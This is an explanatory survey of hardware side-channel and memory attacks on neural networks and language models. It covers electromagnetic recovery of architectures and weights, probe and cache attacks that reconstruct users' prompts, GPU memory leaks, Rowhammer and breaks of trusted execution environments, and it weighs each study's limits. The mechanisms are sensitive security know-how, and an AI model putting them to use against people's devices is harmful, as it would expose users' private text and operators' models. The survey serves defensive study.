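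Training such a network requires recordings labelled with the layer running at each moment. An outside antenna cannot provide these labels, but attackers can run Nvidia's profiler on their own machine to log memory reads and writes together with the layer responsible. The memory activity in these logs rises and falls in much the same pattern as the radio signal, so Xiao and colleagues trained the network first on a large set of logs and then on a small set of radio recordings. This raised accuracy in identifying layers to 97.6%, from 92.5% when training on radio recordings alone.

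The researchers generated 2,820 architectures and ran each one ten times on each of five consumer graphics cards, for a total of 141,000 trials. Most of these trials produced memory logs. The radio recordings came from 26,000 trials of 520 architectures, with half the architectures used for training and half for testing.

ModelSpy identified the type of layer correctly 97.6% of the time and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right, such as kernel size. The first figure counts moments in the recording, so layers that run longer count for more. On a stricter measure, which compares the reconstructed list of layers with the true list, ModelSpy made about one error for every seven layers, and one for every five in ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network. Despite these errors, four reconstructed networks trained on the originals' training data each came within about one percentage point of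 the original's accuracy. An attacker would rarely have that data, but could also use a stolen architecture to help build a surrogate model for other attacks.

In their abstract, Xiao and colleagues report the two headline figures alongside a working distance of up to 6 metres, but they normally placed the antenna 1 metre away. They tested other conditions on only one card, the RTX 3060 Ti, with 100 architectures per condition.

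| Condition | Moments with the right layer type | Correct layer settings |
|---|---|---|
| Close range, no obstacle | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| 5 metres | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy WiFi access point 1 metre from the target | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| The same access point 2 metres away | 96.6% | 85.5% |

Accuracy in identifying layer types fell to 42.3% at 7 metres. Walls made little difference, and results were similar for wood, glass and concrete. In a preliminary test with a larger, parabolic antenna, the attack worked from more than 10 metres.

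An attacker's preparation matters at least as much as distance. When Xiao and colleagues trained on a card from one generation and attacked a card from another, accuracy on layer types averaged 70.5%. Training on networks that ran in PyTorch, a common software library, and attacking the same kinds of network in TensorFlow, another library, gave 66.9%. Training on both libraries raised this to 95.0%. An attacker can therefore prepare for several possible setups, but has to know roughly what they are. ModelSpy also performs poorly on layer designs missing from its training set, such as kernels with an even width.

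None of the five cards was data-centre hardware. A large language model usually runs on several GPUs at once, each emitting its own signal. Xiao and colleagues leave that case to future work and suggest using an antenna for each GPU. They reconstructed variants of BERT, an older language model, but for newer ones they show only that the recordings have visible structure. The tests also used batches of 64 to 784 images, which keep a card busy. A camera that analyses one picture at a time would give a shorter and probably weaker signal.

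### Individual weights at one metre

Horvath and colleagues tried to recover weights from a distance as well. They tuned their receiver to the clock of the GPU's processing cores. The memory clock's signal was much stronger, but they thought the core clock, which is closer to the arithmetic, was more likely to carry information about individual values.

The target was again Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090. The researchers recorded 2 million traces through glass from 100 cm away. They averaged the 500 traces for each of the 4,000 inputs, then used CPA to rank 5,106 candidates for one weight in each of three first-layer matrices. The correct value ranked 0 (the best possible) in one matrix, 4 in another and 11 in the third. The results were better at 25 cm without glass, with half as many traces.

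These results assume that the attacker already knows seven of the eight weights in each sum that the chip stores, which a real attacker would not know at the start. Ranks of 4 and 11 rule out more than 99% of the candidates, but the attacker would still choose the wrong weight without a way to check the other high-ranked candidates. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leak is not yet practical.

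Coarser information was much easier to recover with the same antenna. Each token the model generated appeared as a separate block in the recording, so an eavesdropper could count the tokens in an answer. Larger batches made the blocks longer, but not in proportion to the number of requests.

### What a close probe reveals about users

An attacker who can get a probe next to a device may be more interested in its users than in its model. In principle, CPA can recover a picture as well as a weight, because an attacker who already knows the weights can treat each pixel as the unknown number to guess. But a user normally submits a picture only once, so the attacker gets a single trace and can't average out the noise. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek and colleagues, 2025) lists seven earlier attacks on users'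 inputs, published between 2018 and 2023. All but one used only MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Several of the seven only separated dark pixels from light ones, which reveals a digit's outline but would lose much of a colour photograph.

Liu and colleagues tried to recover only the picture's category. They recorded emissions while a device of the same type as the target processed labelled pictures, then trained a neural network to predict the label from a single trace. This method, called a profiling attack, requires no knowledge of the target's weights or of how its chip works.

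Their main target was the ZCU104, a development board with a reprogrammable chip. When the board ran ResNet18, the attack identified the right digit for 92.8% of MNIST images and the right category for 89.4% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each dataset has ten categories, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. A simpler network on the board leaked less, and the attack identified only 45.6% of its digits. Accuracy against another small network fell only from 84.4% to 80.0% after the researchers took down the measuring equipment and set it up again. The attack failed when they gave that network random weights, which suggests that the leak comes from the trained network's calculations and not merely from loading the image into memory.

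The result on a second device, a Raspberry Pi 3B, calls for more caution. There the attack identified the correct CIFAR-10 category 96.3% of the time, while the Pi ran LeNet5, which Liu and colleagues report is only 72.4% accurate on those images. Oddly, an attacker with about 9,000 noisy traces classified the pictures much better than the network under attack. The attack may have been helped by something other than the pictures, such as a slow drift in the equipment if the researchers recorded one category after another. They ran the two checks that would help to exclude this, one with random weights and one with the equipment set up afresh, only on the ZCU104.

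Leaks from language models matter more because people often run these models on their own hardware to keep their text private. In a first attempt on a Raspberry Pi 5, Liu and colleagues could see the length of an answer and statistically distinguish two particular tokens, but did not recover any text. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) later went further on the same type of computer with Llama 3.2 1B.

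They targeted the last step before the model chooses a token. By then the model has condensed the text so far into a hidden state, *h*, which is a list of 2,048 numbers. It multiplies this list by a matrix *W* with one row for each of the 128,256 tokens it knows:

*z* = *Wh*

Each number in *z* is the score of one token. The multiplication is long, and its emissions depend on *h*, so a trace of it contains information about the token the model is about to produce.

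Alhalawani and colleagues placed a near-field probe on the underside of the board, opposite the processor. They recorded 120,750 traces while the model produced one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression". They converted each trace into a spectrogram, an image that shows which frequencies are present at each moment, and retrained an image-recognition network to identify the word. The network was right 97.2% of the time. Networks given the raw traces were right only 5% to 7% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Using only 250 traces per word, rather than the full set, still gave 89.0% accuracy.

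A list of 50 words covers very little of what a model can write, so the researchers also trained a network to predict *h* itself. They multiplied the prediction by *W*, which is public, to get a score for every token. For the 50 words in the training set, the correct token came first 94.3% of the time, but the network had seen thousands of examples of each word and could have learned 50 typical hidden states. A fairer test used 25 words that were not in the training set. After several improvements to the training, the correct token had a median rank of 54 out of 128,256 and was among the top hundred for 67% of traces, but it was never in the top five. The method can find words related to an unfamiliar one. For example, an intermediate version predicted "doctor" or "patient" when the word was "clinic".

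Finally, the researchers trained a second language model to reconstruct users' prompts from hidden states, using about 2.7 million prompts they had run through their own copy of the original model. Given hidden states predicted from emissions, the second model produced prompts close in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The sensitive word was correct in 88.7% of cases. For a prompt containing "pregnancy", the model returned "Please echo back the phrase 'hello pregnancy' verbatim."

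But every prompt in this test asked the model to say only "hello" followed by one word, and only that word changed between prompts. A system that identified the word and filled in the same request around it every time would have scored about as well, so the experiment does not show that emissions reveal the wording of an ordinary conversation.

Other test conditions also made the attack easier. The researchers fixed the processor's speed at 1,500 MHz, and a signal from the board marked exactly when the multiplication took place. The training and test traces came from the same collection. Alhalawani and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would face changing processor speeds and differences between sessions. They suggest locating the multiplication by matching patterns in the trace, and collecting training data under a wider range of conditions.

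### What distance costs

Distance hinders the recovery of a single weight much more than the recovery of an architecture, because a weight affects the signal for much less time than a layer does. ModelSpy's receiver takes 8 million samples per second and averages them in groups of 800, so each point in the final recording covers 0.1 milliseconds. A layer that runs for 10 milliseconds still spans 100 points, with much of the noise removed. The same averaging would erase the signal from a single weight, because 0.1 milliseconds contains about 256,000 clock cycles at 2,565 MHz, and any one product changes a register in only a few of them. To reduce the noise when recovering a weight, the attacker has to repeat the whole computation instead.

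The number of traces an attacker needs grows quickly as the antenna moves away. In the far field, doubling the distance halves the signal. If noise dominates the recording, the correlation also halves, and the attacker needs four times as many traces. By this rough rule, moving *Kraken*'s antenna from 1 metre to 5 would raise the number of traces needed from 2 million to 50 million. At ten runs per second, collecting the traces for one weight would take 58 days, even with its seven neighbours already known.

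The distance from which an attacker can recover users' words probably lies somewhere in between. On the slowed Raspberry Pi, the multiplication that reveals a token lasts 22.5 milliseconds, far longer than any single product, but an attacker usually gets only one recording of it. Alhalawani and colleagues made all their measurements with the probe against the board, so the maximum distance remains unknown.

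## What can another program on the same machine learn?

A program running on the same machine as a neural network can learn about it without a probe or antenna. The operating system stops one program from reading another's memory, but the two still share caches, memory chips and often a graphics processor. How long a program's own memory reads take therefore depends partly on what other programs are doing, and the program can time those reads with the processor's clock. Researchers have used this sharing to work out a network's architecture and to reconstruct conversations with a language model.

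The other program may belong to another cloud customer, or it may be an app on the user's own computer. Programs running under one operating system share much more than programs in separate virtual machines do, and the most detailed leaks depend on that extra sharing.

### Timing a shared cache

A cache is a small, fast store on the processor chip that holds recently used data. Each core usually has two private caches, L1 and L2, and all the cores share a larger last-level cache. Data moves in fixed-size blocks called lines, typically of 64 bytes. Each address belongs to one set, a small group of slots where its line can go. When a set is full, a new line pushes out an old one. Reading from the cache is much faster than reading from main memory, so a program can tell from the delay whether its data was still in the cache.

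The Flush+Reload attack uses memory that the spy and the victim share. Operating systems often keep one copy of a library or file in memory and let every program that needs it read that copy.

1. The spy uses an ordinary processor instruction to remove one line of the shared copy from the caches.
2. It waits while the victim runs.
3. It reads the line again. A fast read means that the victim has used the line in the meantime.

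Prime+Probe does not need shared memory.

1. The spy fills a cache set with its own data.
2. It waits while the victim runs.
3. It reads its own data again. A slow read means that another program has used the same set and pushed the spy's data out.

With Flush+Reload, the spy learns which memory line the victim used, but with Prime+Probe it learns only which cache set the line maps to. On a computer with 8 GB of memory and a 64-set L1 cache, about two million lines map to each set, so the spy needs other information to narrow down which one was used.

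### Counting blocks to measure a layer

Networks that run on ordinary processors spend much of their time multiplying matrices, using code from a few popular libraries. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) showed that a spy program can work out the size of each matrix by watching that code run.

The libraries cut large matrices into blocks that fit in the caches. For each block, they call one function to copy the data into a buffer and another to multiply it. The spy monitors a line of code inside each function and counts the calls. The block size is public for OpenBLAS, an open-source library. For MKL, Intel's closed-source library, Yan and colleagues found the block size by enlarging a test matrix until the number of blocks went up by one.

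The count alone gives only a rough size, because the last blocks are smaller than the rest. OpenBLAS makes the last two blocks equal, so the spy can estimate their size from how long the last one takes. The number of rows is

*m* = (*N* − 2)*P* + 2*P* × *t*<sub>last</sub>/*t*<sub>full</sub>

where *N* is the number of blocks, *P* is the number of rows in a full block, and the two *t* values are the times for the last block and a full one. Suppose a full block has 500 rows, and the spy counts four blocks, the last of which takes 80% as long as a full one. The matrix then has 2 × 500 + 2 × 500 × 0.8 = 1,800 rows.

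The attacker next infers each layer's dimensions from the matrix sizes. A dense layer's weight matrix has one row for each incoming value and one column for each neuron, so its dimensions give the layer's size. For a convolutional layer, the software rearranges the layer's input into a matrix with *c* × *k*² rows, where *c* is the number of kernels in the previous layer and *k* is the width of the current layer's kernels. If the previous layer has 64 kernels and the matrix has 576 rows, then *k*² is 9 and the kernels are 3 × 3.

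Since *k* must be a whole number, the spy can also use this formula to correct small measurement errors. If no whole number fits, the two layers are not directly connected. An unusually long pause between multiplications suggests a shortcut, where the network adds in the output of an earlier layer.

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on two image-recognition networks and counted how many architectures remained possible.

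| Network | Possible architectures before the attack | After, with OpenBLAS | After, with MKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | More than 4 × 10<sup>35</sup> | 16 | 64 |
| ResNet-50 | More than 5.8 × 10<sup>46</sup> | 512 | 6,144 |

An attacker could train all 16 candidates for VGG-16 and keep the most accurate. The starting figures assume that the attacker already knows the number and type of layers, which makes them conservative in one respect. But they also assume that each convolutional layer has a multiple of 64 kernels, which suits these two standard networks but might not suit a custom one. The method gives only a range for a matrix dimension smaller than two full blocks, which is why many of ResNet-50's layers were harder to measure.

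Yan and colleagues ran the spy and the victim under the same operating system on a four-core workstation. They demonstrated Prime+Probe on a single matrix multiplication and used Flush+Reload for the complete networks, but said that either would work. They did not try the attack in a cloud, where the spy would first have to get onto the victim's processor.

### Reading a conversation from a lookup table

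Anyone can look up the architecture of a downloadable language model, so a spying program on the same machine is more likely to be after the user's text. The model's first step makes that text unusually easy to observe. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, by reading one row of a large table. Token 500 always uses row 500, so the memory address being read identifies the token. Each token the model generates becomes input for the next step, so these reads reveal the answer as well as the prompt.

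Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, monitored this table with Flush+Reload. Many programs that run models on personal computers save memory by using the model file in place instead of making a private copy. A spy program that opens the same file, even with read-only permission, shares that memory and can check one address in every row of the table. It needs no administrator rights and never sends the model a prompt.

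On recent Intel processors, the standard method initially produced 5.6 million false hits per second. The cause was the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data a program is likely to need soon. It detected the addresses in the spy program's list and loaded the data at all of them. Gao and colleagues avoided this by storing each address as its distance from a base address, so that the prefetcher no longer identified the entries as addresses.

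The answer is easier to recover than the prompt, because the model generates the answer one token at a time. On one test machine, the hits came about every 10 milliseconds. A gap of 20 milliseconds suggests that the spy missed a token, and an extra hit between two regular ones is probably noise. But the prompt's tokens pass through the table at almost the same time, so the spy learns which words the prompt contains but not their order.

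The researchers trained one language model to repair the answer and another to put the prompt's words in order, using the repaired answer as context. They made the training data by randomly adding and removing tokens in ordinary text, so they did not need recordings from the victim.

Across five models running in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, the reconstructed answers had an average character-level similarity of 94.8% to the originals. Prompts averaged 82.7%, but those of about 180 to 210 tokens scored only 32% to 34%, because the number of possible token orders grows very quickly with length.

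Gao and colleagues also report that the attack revealed the meaning of 99.9% of prompts, but we can infer little about the cache from that figure. When they gave the second model only the reconstructed answer, with none of the tokens observed in the prompt, it still succeeded 95.8% of the time by the same measure. An answer usually reveals the subject of the question. The overlap in individual words is better evidence, since it rose from 54.8% to 82.8% when the model also received the observed tokens.

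The number of exposed computers depends on where the embedding table is stored. The attack worked on all ten programs that Gao and colleagues tested when the main processor ran the model. It still worked on nine when a GPU did most of the computation, because those nine read the table on the main processor. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers library, which did the lookup on the GPU. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, argue that the table stays on the GPU whenever the whole model fits there, and that this is common. Gao and colleagues' tests, which used default settings and 20 samples per program, suggest that programs did not usually keep the table on the GPU in early 2025.

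Weiss and colleagues also describe *Spill The Beans* (2025), by Andrew Adiletta and Berk Sunar. It applied Flush+Reload to embeddings in memory shared by the main processor and an Nvidia GPU, and recovered tokens and parts of API keys, the secret codes that programs use to log in to online services. Keys are hard to recover because they are random, so an attacker can't fill in missing characters from context. The attack requires a non-default memory setting.

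A program can stop sharing the table by loading a private copy of the model. In Gao and colleagues' tests, llama.cpp was then 17% slower to load and used nearly 32% more memory when two or more copies ran at once. A private copy doesn't help if the operating system merges identical pages of memory, because the spy can then recreate the sharing by loading its own copy.

### Turning tokens back into text

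A language model also needs a table to turn its output token numbers back into text. Weiss and colleagues attacked this step because it normally runs on the main processor even when the model runs entirely on a GPU. The table is private to the program, so they had to use Prime+Probe, and they chose the small L1 cache because the larger shared cache took too long to check. An L1 attack requires the spy to run on the same physical core as the victim. Many processors make that possible through simultaneous multithreading, which Intel calls Hyper-Threading and which lets one core run two programs at once.

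For a simple table whose entries take up *E* bytes each, token number *r* falls in cache set

*c* = ⌊(*rE* mod 4096) / 64⌋

where 4,096 bytes is the usual size of a memory page and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 32-byte entries, tokens 5 and 133 both fall in set 2. A model with 128,000 tokens has an average of 2,000 in each of the 64 sets, so knowing the set leaves many possible words.

The lookup is also very brief, so the spy uses Flush+Reload to detect when the library code that performs the conversion runs. This works because programs share that code. In one setup, the spy started its Prime+Probe measurement 8 microseconds later. In a test with simulated calls, the spy detected 97.66% of them with no false alarms.

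Even with good timing, a classifier identified the token from a single measurement less than 1% of the time. Weiss and colleagues therefore sorted the measurements into 64 groups and trained a language model to translate sequences of groups into text. Each group provides at most 6 bits of information, but identifying one of 128,000 tokens takes about 17, so the language model has to infer the rest from context.

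Before it can do this, the spy must learn how the running program has arranged its table. It sends prompts whose answers it knows and records the cache activity they produce. This took about six minutes with 250 requests to repeat chosen tokens. Many local model servers accept prompts from any program on the computer, so the spy may need no special access. Restarting the server changes the arrangement, and the spy must then start again.

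The researchers tested most settings by combining separate recordings of individual tokens into complete texts. For general conversation, an AI judge accepted between 25.5% and 61.6% of the reconstructed 32-token openings as equivalent to the originals. They then attacked OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents, while it was generating text. The success rate was 30.1%, down from 61.6% in the matching controlled test.

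The 30.1% figure may be too high, because the judge was lenient. In one example it accepted a reconstruction that had turned "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" into "Cyanobacteria and fungi", which would be useless to someone trying to learn about a user's health. Other reconstructions were exact, so the attack can expose private text. However, the spy has no sure way to tell a correct sentence from a plausible mistake.

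Turning off simultaneous multithreading blocks this attack, but Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25% to 35%, which few people would accept on a personal computer.

Both conversation attacks require a malicious program already on the user's machine. If that program runs with the user's own permissions, it may be able to read saved chats directly, which would be much easier. These cache attacks matter more where the operating system keeps apps from reading one another's files. But a restriction strict enough to protect the chats might also stop the program from opening the model file, as Gao and colleagues' main method requires. Weiss and colleagues' attack needs only the shared library and permission to send prompts.

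### Sharing a graphics processor

Two customers can share a GPU by taking turns on it or by renting separate partitions of it. They can also use different GPUs in the same server. In each case, they may compete for some of the same hardware, and one who is spying on the other can time the resulting delays.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe *Leaky DNN*, an attack on the first arrangement that recovered layer sizes and other architectural details from delays as a GPU switched between programs. Partitions do not remove the problem entirely, because programs can still share a driver, which the *PAGE404* attack targeted.

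In *Spy in the GPU-box*, cited by Mohammadi and colleagues, a spy program on one GPU competed for cache space on another and inferred information about the model running there. Nvidia's reply to *PAGE404* assumed that cloud companies keep untrusted customers off shared NVLink connections. If they do, a spy program cannot use those connections to reach another customer's GPU.

A spy can get finer detail from performance counters, which record hardware events such as memory reads to help developers make programs faster. Counters are particularly useful against mixture-of-experts models, which have layers with several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. In each of these layers, a small network called a router chooses a few experts for each token. The choice depends on the text, so a spy who can tell which experts ran learns something about that text.

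Weiss and colleagues describe MoEcho, an attack by Ding and colleagues that used these patterns to infer prompts and reconstruct answers. It works on the same principle as Jo and colleagues' attack on inactive neurons, but an expert is much larger than a neuron and leaves a clearer trace. One version reads GPU performance counters. Another runs on the main processor and must share both the victim's core and the memory pages that hold the experts. Weiss and colleagues consider the counters and the shared pages non-standard, so an operator who withholds them would block these versions. A dense model uses the same blocks for every token, so it has no router to observe.

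### Data that a GPU does not erase

In January 2024, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that exposed language-model responses to other programs through a GPU's local memory. Programs use this small working area for intermediate results, and vulnerable GPUs did not clear it between programs.

According to ITPro's *GPU memory vulnerability could allow hackers to access LLM responses*, researchers used a GPU memory flaw to listen in on another user's conversation with a language model. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the flaw could leak about 5.5 MB each time a program launched a task on the GPU, and answering one prompt takes many such tasks. The spy only has to run a program on the GPU, contrary to one expert's claim to ITPro that the attack required physical access.

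The flaw affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. When ITPro reported it, the companies had responded as follows:

- Imagination had issued a full fix.
- Qualcomm had issued a partial fix.
- Apple had replied to the researchers without giving details of its patch.
- AMD planned a new mode by March 2024 that would clear local memory and stop programs running in parallel. Administrators would have to turn it on.

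Nvidia and Intel GPUs already cleared local memory between programs.

### When a neighbour can change memory

Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips, which store bits as small electric charges in rows of cells. If a program reads the same rows many times in quick succession, it can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits.

A flipped bit can do a lot of damage to a neural network. For example, the weight 0.5 becomes 32,768 in the common 16-bit floating-point format if the highest bit of its exponent flips. *GPUHammer Vulnerability*, a post by the hardware-security company Eclypsium, reports that flips on an Nvidia A6000 could reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. Banerjee and colleagues describe how an attacker might cause such flips without running a program on the machine. A malicious prompt would trigger a software bug that makes the system repeatedly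 read the memory rows beside the weights. They present this as an illustration and do not report an experiment.

Rowhammer can also expose data. Whether a cell flips depends partly on the bits stored in adjacent rows, so an attacker can watch for flips in their own memory and infer some of another program's bits. This is a side channel, because the attacker never reads the other program's memory.

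Two newer attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, do more than corrupt weights. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) explains that GeForge flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which control the memory each program can reach. After a suitable flip, the attacker's program can read and write the GPU's memory and, through it, the main computer's memory. In a demonstration on an RTX 3060, the attack gained full administrator control of the machine. The researchers said that both attacks could do the same on an RTX 6000. An attacker with this control can copy the weights directly, without a side channel.

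Changing a model and learning about it are separate kinds of harm, even when one weakness allows both. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, an October 2026 CNN report on Scripps News, covers an experiment on the first kind, in which the company Eclypsium altered a model's weights through auxiliary computers that help run a data-centre server. The altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

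The attack needed network access to one of those auxiliary computers, and certain protections had to be off. Nvidia said that strong memory protections can block it and that the scenarios were not new to the industry. An attacker with this access could also steal data by reading the server's memory, which would not be a side channel.

### What cloud customers still share

Mohammadi and colleagues say that customers typically share processors and GPUs on Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. They cite an earlier attack paper rather than the companies' own terms, so their claim is weak evidence about current practice. Each attack also needs the spy and the victim to share a particular part of the machine, so being on the same machine is not enough.

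| Attack | What the spy must share with the victim | What a cloud company would have to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Cache Telepathy with Prime+Probe | Last-level cache | Two customers on one processor, with no division of the cache |
| Cache Telepathy with Flush+Reload | Library code in memory | Two customers on one processor, and merging of their identical memory pages |
| Gao and colleagues' embedding attack | The model's embedding table in memory | The same, with the table on the main processor |
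| Weiss and colleagues' attack on text conversion | One physical core and library code | The same merging, two customers on one core, and prompts from the spy to the victim's model |
| PAGE404 | The driver beneath a partitioned GPU | Different customers in partitions of one GPU |
| LeftoverLocals | A vulnerable GPU | Customers taking turns on a GPU that does not clear local memory |
| GeForge | GPU memory chips | Two customers running their own code on one vulnerable GPU |

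The attacks that recover the most text are the hardest to use between cloud customers. On a personal computer, the operating system shares library code automatically, and a spy can often open the model file. Customers in separate virtual machines have separate operating systems, so they share library code or a model file in memory only if the cloud company merges identical pages. In 2018, Yan and colleagues described such merging as widespread, but a company can turn it off without changing its hardware.

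Prime+Probe would still work after that change. A cloud company can stop it by giving each customer a separate part of the last-level cache, which some Intel server processors support, but this leaves each customer with less cache. It can also keep different customers off the same processor, but then it loses the savings from sharing hardware.

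## Do encrypted memory and trusted hardware stop a hostile operator?

Separating customers on shared hardware protects them only if the cloud company can be trusted to do it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware designed to protect a program even from the machine's operator, and it stops the operator from simply reading the program's memory. But researchers have recovered a model's weights from inside a TEE, and in 2025 other researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that prove a TEE is genuine.

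### What a TEE promises

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list three properties:

- **Confidentiality.** The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operating system never has.
- **Integrity.** The hardware detects tampering with that memory.
- **Attestation.** The hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded. A remote customer can check that the signature traces back to the manufacturer.

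Attestation makes the other two properties useful to someone far away. For example, a company can keep its weights encrypted and send the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running the right program inside a TEE.

Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so developers don't have to adapt their software.

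A language model also needs protection on the GPU. Nvidia added it in 2023, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). The GPU runs only firmware with a valid signature. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the GPU also agrees on a secret key with the driver on the main processor. The processor then encrypts data before placing it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both chips can reach. Commands to the GPU are also encrypted, and so is traffic between GPUs on the B200 machine that Asad and Grunseid tested. Confidential mode disables Nvidia's detailed profiling tools and restricts fine-grained timers because both could leak protected data.

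The customer checks one attestation from the processor and another from the GPU. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, points out that the GPU still depends on the processor's TEE for the security of the whole system.

### What the operator can see without reading memory

A co-tenant has to infer what a program is doing from noisy cache timings. The operator has better tools because it controls the operating system, which still manages memory and processor time for a program it cannot read.

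Operating systems track memory pages in page tables, where a hostile operator can mark one of an enclave's pages as missing. When the enclave next needs that page, the processor stops and hands control to the operating system to supply it, so the operator learns which page the enclave was using. Researchers call this a controlled channel.

Page requests alone give limited detail, because an enclave can use the same page many times after requesting it once. With a free tool called SGX-Step, the operator can get an exact count of the instructions that ran on each page. The tool sets the processor's timer to interrupt the enclave after every instruction, then checks the page tables to see which pages the enclave used.

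Intel does not promise that SGX will prevent leaks through memory access patterns. It leaves developers to write code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) showed what can happen to a neural network when developers do not do this.

### Recovering weights from an exponential function

Spielman and colleagues attacked networks that ran on TensorFlow Lite Micro, a Google library for small devices, inside an SGX enclave. Their main target used the exponential function, *e<sup>x</sup>*, as the activation function in its first layer. The standard code for this function, `expf`, returns after 17 instructions if the input is above about 88.72, because the result is too large to store, and after 18 if the input is below about −103.97, because the result is too close to zero. Most inputs in between take longer.

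The operator can therefore tell which side of a threshold the input was on. Take a neuron with one input *x*, a secret weight *w* and a secret bias *b*, which passes *wx* + *b* to `expf`. The attacker tries different values of *x* and finds that the function starts to overflow at 173.44 and to underflow at −211.94. This gives two equations:

173.44*w* + *b* = 88.72

−211.94*w* + *b* = −103.97

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 385.38*w* = 192.69, so *w* is 0.5 and *b* is 2. The attacker can work this out without seeing the network's output.

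A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns, its 11 weights and its bias, so the attacker needs 12 equations. To get each equation, the attacker sets ten inputs to small random values and uses binary search to find the value of the eleventh at which the neuron reaches a threshold. The equations must include both thresholds, because if they all used 88.72, a neuron whose weights are all zero and whose bias is 88.72 would also satisfy them.

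The network predicted insurance costs. Its first layer had 100 neurons, with 1,100 weights and 100 biases, a little over half of all its parameters. The number of runs needed for the layer is

*Q* = *P* × *N* × *S*

where *P* is the number of unknowns per neuron, *N* is the number of neurons and *S* is the number of search steps. A short calibration comes first, to find the sign of each weight and a good starting point.

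| Search steps | Runs for the whole layer | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24,000 | 0.8% | 450% |
| 25 | 30,000 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 55 | 66,000 | 0.04% | 15% |

In a sample log, 1,439 runs took 953 seconds. At that speed, the full search would take about 12 hours.

Spielman and colleagues say in their introduction that they recovered every weight and bias to more than five decimal places, but in their results they report at least three. Neither claim is consistent with a maximum error of 15%. They suspect that rounding causes problems in neurons with very small weights. In a test with 25 steps, adding three equations per neuron reduced the maximum error by 28%.

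The weights of later layers were much harder to recover. In a second network, the first layer used the sigmoid function, whose output is always between 0 and 1, so the attackers could not send large numbers into the next layer. They found smaller thresholds there, but could not determine the signs they needed to solve for the weights.

The attack also requires a service that accepts numbers of any size. Scaling inputs to a fixed range would block the fast search, and a limit on queries would slow it down. Spielman and colleagues regard both as extra precautions. Their main remedy is to rewrite the functions so that neither the instructions executed nor the memory addresses accessed depend on the data, as cryptographers already do.

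Some libraries avoid the leak, though usually by accident. TensorFlow Lite Micro's ReLU function had no data-dependent branch at the library's usual compiler setting, but had one when the researchers turned optimisation off. PyTorch's softmax was safe only if the processor reported support for certain fast instructions. Inside an SGX enclave, the untrusted operating system usually supplies that report, so a hostile operator could falsify it and make the program use the leaky version.

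Intel's partial hardware fix, AEX-Notify, prevents the operator from counting individual instructions. Developers have to turn it on, and it leaves page requests visible. Moving from an enclave to a protected virtual machine does not remove the problem, because researchers have demonstrated single-stepping on both AMD SEV and Intel TDX.

None of this shows that an operator could recover a large language model's weights from a confidential GPU. Spielman and colleagues attacked small networks on the main processor, and a chatbot user cannot choose arbitrary numbers as inputs. Users' text may be more exposed if the server looks up each token's embedding on the main processor. In Llama 3.2 1B, each row of the embedding table contains 2,048 16-bit numbers, or 4,096 bytes, which is exactly one page. An operator who tracked page requests could identify each token, or narrow it down to two tokens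 in adjacent rows if the rows did not line up with the pages.

### Tapping the memory bus

An operator with physical access can also put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. Two groups of researchers used interposers to defeat TEEs in three attacks published in 2025. One group published WireTap and later extended it to newer memory as TEE.fail.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Result |
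|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Read and changed memory protected by SGX; also broke SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted the key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |

Battering RAM actively interferes with memory. As The Hacker News (2025) describes it, the interposer behaves normally during the computer's start-up checks. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

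WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks that exploit deterministic memory encryption in server processors. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can't read the data directly but can see when a value repeats. If there are only a few possible values, the observer can build a dictionary that matches each ciphertext to its value.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this to steal the key that certifies Intel's attestations. They modified the operating system to route the data they wanted through the memory module with the interposer. They paused the enclave at the right moments through a controlled channel, and emptied the cache so that the data had to cross the bus.

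To sign a message, the enclave fills a table with precalculated values, then uses successive groups of bits in a secret number to choose which entries to read. The researchers recorded the encrypted entries as the enclave filled the table, then matched them with the later lookups. Each match revealed another group of bits, and one signature was enough to recover the key.

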